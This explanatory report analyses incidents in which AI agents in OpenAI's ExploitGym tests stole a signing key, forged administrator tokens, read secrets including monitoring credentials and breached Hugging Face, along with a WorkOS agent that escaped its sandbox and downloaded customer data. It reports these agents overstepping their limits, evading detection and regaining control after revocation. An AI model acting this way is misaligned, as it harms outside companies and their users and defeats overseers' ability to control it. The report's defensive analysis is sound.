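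Before this theft, agents had to get every valid token from the server. Staff could revoke the tokens and block the way the agents had obtained them, as they did on 5 July. With the signing key, the agents no longer needed the server to issue anything:

- If staff revoked a forged token, the agents could make another with a new identifier.
- If a token expired, the agents could replace it, or give the next one a much later expiry date.
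- If a monitor watched for unusual token requests, it would find none, because the agents made the tokens themselves.

If an attacker steals a signing key and uses it to forge a token, a service that checks each token against a record of those issued can refuse the forgery. A service that checks only the signature will accept it until staff withdraw the stolen key. Staff must also close the route the attacker used to steal the key, or the attacker can copy the new one.

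OpenAI's package server still accepted the stolen key on 19 July. That day, agents running on a different research model found the key material and the code for forging tokens, which earlier agents had left in a part of the server that anyone could read. They made a new administrator token and regained control. Removing malware would not have kept them out because, as OpenAI points out, they could make new credentials whenever they wanted and didn't need to keep malware on the server.

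The stolen key was six days old by then. If OpenAI had replaced it every day, the copy would have been useless to the second group of agents, unless the first group could have stolen the replacements too.

Hugging Face lost signing material as well. On 12 July, an agent used it to forge a token and download a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. The user could not have prevented this by replacing their own tokens, because the agent didn't use any of them.

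### Five and a half hours on 19 July

OpenAI's monitoring tool noticed the second takeover of the package server because roles connected with the server were making unusual calls to the company's identity systems. The agents were still active while staff investigated:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 14:43 | Agents have stolen tokens from a build system and used cloud credentials to read 956 stored secrets |
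| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of the machine that runs the package server |
| 16:48 | An agent creates a new administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the ExploitGym runs |
| 00:55 on 20 July | Responders delete the new administrator account |

The 956 secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used them, but an attacker with these credentials might be able to interfere with later alerts. A company should therefore keep its monitoring credentials out of reach of the systems it monitors.

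Agents can leave a lot behind after they lose a token. During the clean-up in the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

Responders also found Hugging Face credentials in the files that agents had stored at Organization 1, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two. Drawing on a conference talk by OpenAI, Willison (2026) describes this exchange in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* as the moment OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI had also contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data.

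Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account. The two companies collected this evidence separately, so the link between the incidents is well supported. The case also shows how hard it is to recognise an attack that spans companies. OpenAI had records of the agents' tests and Hugging Face had records of the damage, but for several days neither company connected the two.

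### Where the defences held

One GPT-5.6 agent obtained the temporary credentials of a Hugging Face data-processing machine. The credentials let it read information about that machine and the program running on it, but the system denied its attempts to list other parts of the cluster or read stored secrets. The credentials were still valid, so their narrow permissions, rather than expiry, stopped the agent.

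Agents obtained both the temporary credentials and the connector secret from the same company, in each case through a data-processing machine. The temporary credentials gave them almost no further access, but with the connector secret they could reach about 54 clusters.

Hugging Face's rotation of the two stolen credentials also protected against further misuse. Agents had left files at Organization 1 where the public could reach them, and anyone who found the credentials there after the rotation could not have used them.

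In a third case, on 13 July, an agent changed one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed adding the change to the main version. The proposal was closed, and the change didn't reach production. OpenAI's account doesn't make clear whether a review stopped it or the agent abandoned it.

### What the two companies changed

Both companies fixed the specific flaws and rebuilt the affected machines. Their other changes affected all three defences:

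| Area | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July | Replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution |
| Access | Removed the package server from the sandbox environment, and is limiting outside connections with two independent layers of network controls | Set stricter rules on which programs may run in its clusters |
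| Detection | Is adding sensors, decoys and a monitor that reads models' reasoning and actions | Improved its detection of serious threats |
| Response | Is building tools to stop a whole class of tests at once, and set a deadline for deciding whether to pause | Pages a responder within minutes, on any day |

OpenAI's plan relies much more on isolation and monitoring than on credentials, and it sets no new maximum lifetime for tokens or signing keys. That is reasonable for access tokens, because the agents could often get new ones. It is less reassuring for signing keys, because a copied key was still useful after six days.

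OpenAI says that if its new reasoning monitor had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI tested the monitor on an attack it already understood, and it gives no false-alarm rate. An earlier page alone might not have prevented the breach. When staff received an alert on 27 June, they found its cause and let the run continue.

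The new deadline more directly addresses the failure in June, when the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. If staff who are paged about a severe alert can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. Some false alarms will therefore interrupt harmless research. A company might accept this for its experiments but not for an agent that answers customers all day, where holding individual actions would be less disruptive.

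### The agent in WorkOS's sales application

The researcher's agent that entered WorkOS's sales application with a developer's predictable credential did much less damage. The first confirmed access was on 25 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) reports that the agent retrieved records in bulk on 30 October and that WorkOS noticed an unusually high number of customer-record queries the same day. The company traced them to the application and closed public access. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) reports that an employee spotted the heavy use, but only after the bulk download had finished. The agent obtained customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers, and details of sales and support conversations.

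WorkOS disclosed the breach on 2 November, before it had identified the researcher. Its *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) describes an ongoing investigation, and its *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) names the source four days later. The researcher's confession therefore explained a breach that WorkOS had already disclosed.

*Un agent IA a accédé aux données de WorkOS* (menow.fr) reports that an outside investigation firm compared the researcher's records with WorkOS's logs and found that the times and requests matched. This is good evidence that the researcher's agent was responsible. The claim that the researcher deleted the data is weaker because it rests on his or her word. Nobody has published how the agent got out of its test environment.

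The high volume of queries led to the agent's detection, so a slower download might have gone unnoticed for longer. An alert for any use of a developer's credential from the internet could have caught the first access on 25 October, five days before the bulk download. Help Net Security adds that the application ran on an older platform, which WorkOS had not yet replaced with one with stronger basic protections. WorkOS now uses ARTEX to look for other exposed systems.

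In all three of these intrusions, the companies took longer to notice the problem than to make it public, or about as long:

| Intrusion | First known access or theft | Noticed | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's production systems | 11 July | Probably 13 July or later | 16 July |
| OpenAI's package server, after the key theft | 13 July | 19 July | 21 July |
| WorkOS's sales application | 25 October | 30 October | 2 November |

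The second row makes OpenAI look better than it should, because agents first took over the package server on 26 June and staff saw signs of it the next day.

### How far these cases apply to ordinary agents

The July incident took place under unusual conditions. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, turned off safeguards and let some of them run for far longer than its products do. It had also trained the research model to be persistent. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

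These conditions probably made a break-in much more likely. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI repeated the hacking tests with the instructions and surrounding software that its Codex coding product uses, and found that the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall to less than 1 percent of its previous level. OpenAI also ran Codex's automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they happen, on records of the incident, and says it would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. Both results come from OpenAI's tests of its own products, and the first still leaves some attacks.

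The incident therefore provides very little evidence of how often the accounting company's support agent would try to break into another system. Estimating this would require a count of all the comparable tasks in which agents stayed within their limits, which none of these reports includes.

Agents had crossed system boundaries during other tasks before the hacking tests. In May, one agent tried to break through the package server because it couldn't open links it needed to fill in a spreadsheet. Another used a stranger's leaked Hugging Face token to look for a missing protein file. A support agent that can't open a customer's attachment faces the same kind of obstacle. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around such obstacles, which could encourage them to do it in other settings.

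The cases are better evidence about the defences than about the agents, because the defences work or fail in the same way against a criminal and a misbehaving agent. A stolen signing key works for either, a credential with narrow permissions limits what either can do, and an alert stops neither if staff decide to ignore it.

Smaller companies might find it harder to learn what happened in an incident like this. OpenAI had detailed records of its agents' tests and brought in outside investigators. Schneier quotes Hugging Face as saying it reconstructed the agents' actions from logs they had left on an outside sandbox, then matched these with its own platform's logs. Without the sandbox logs, Hugging Face would have had only the traces on its own systems.
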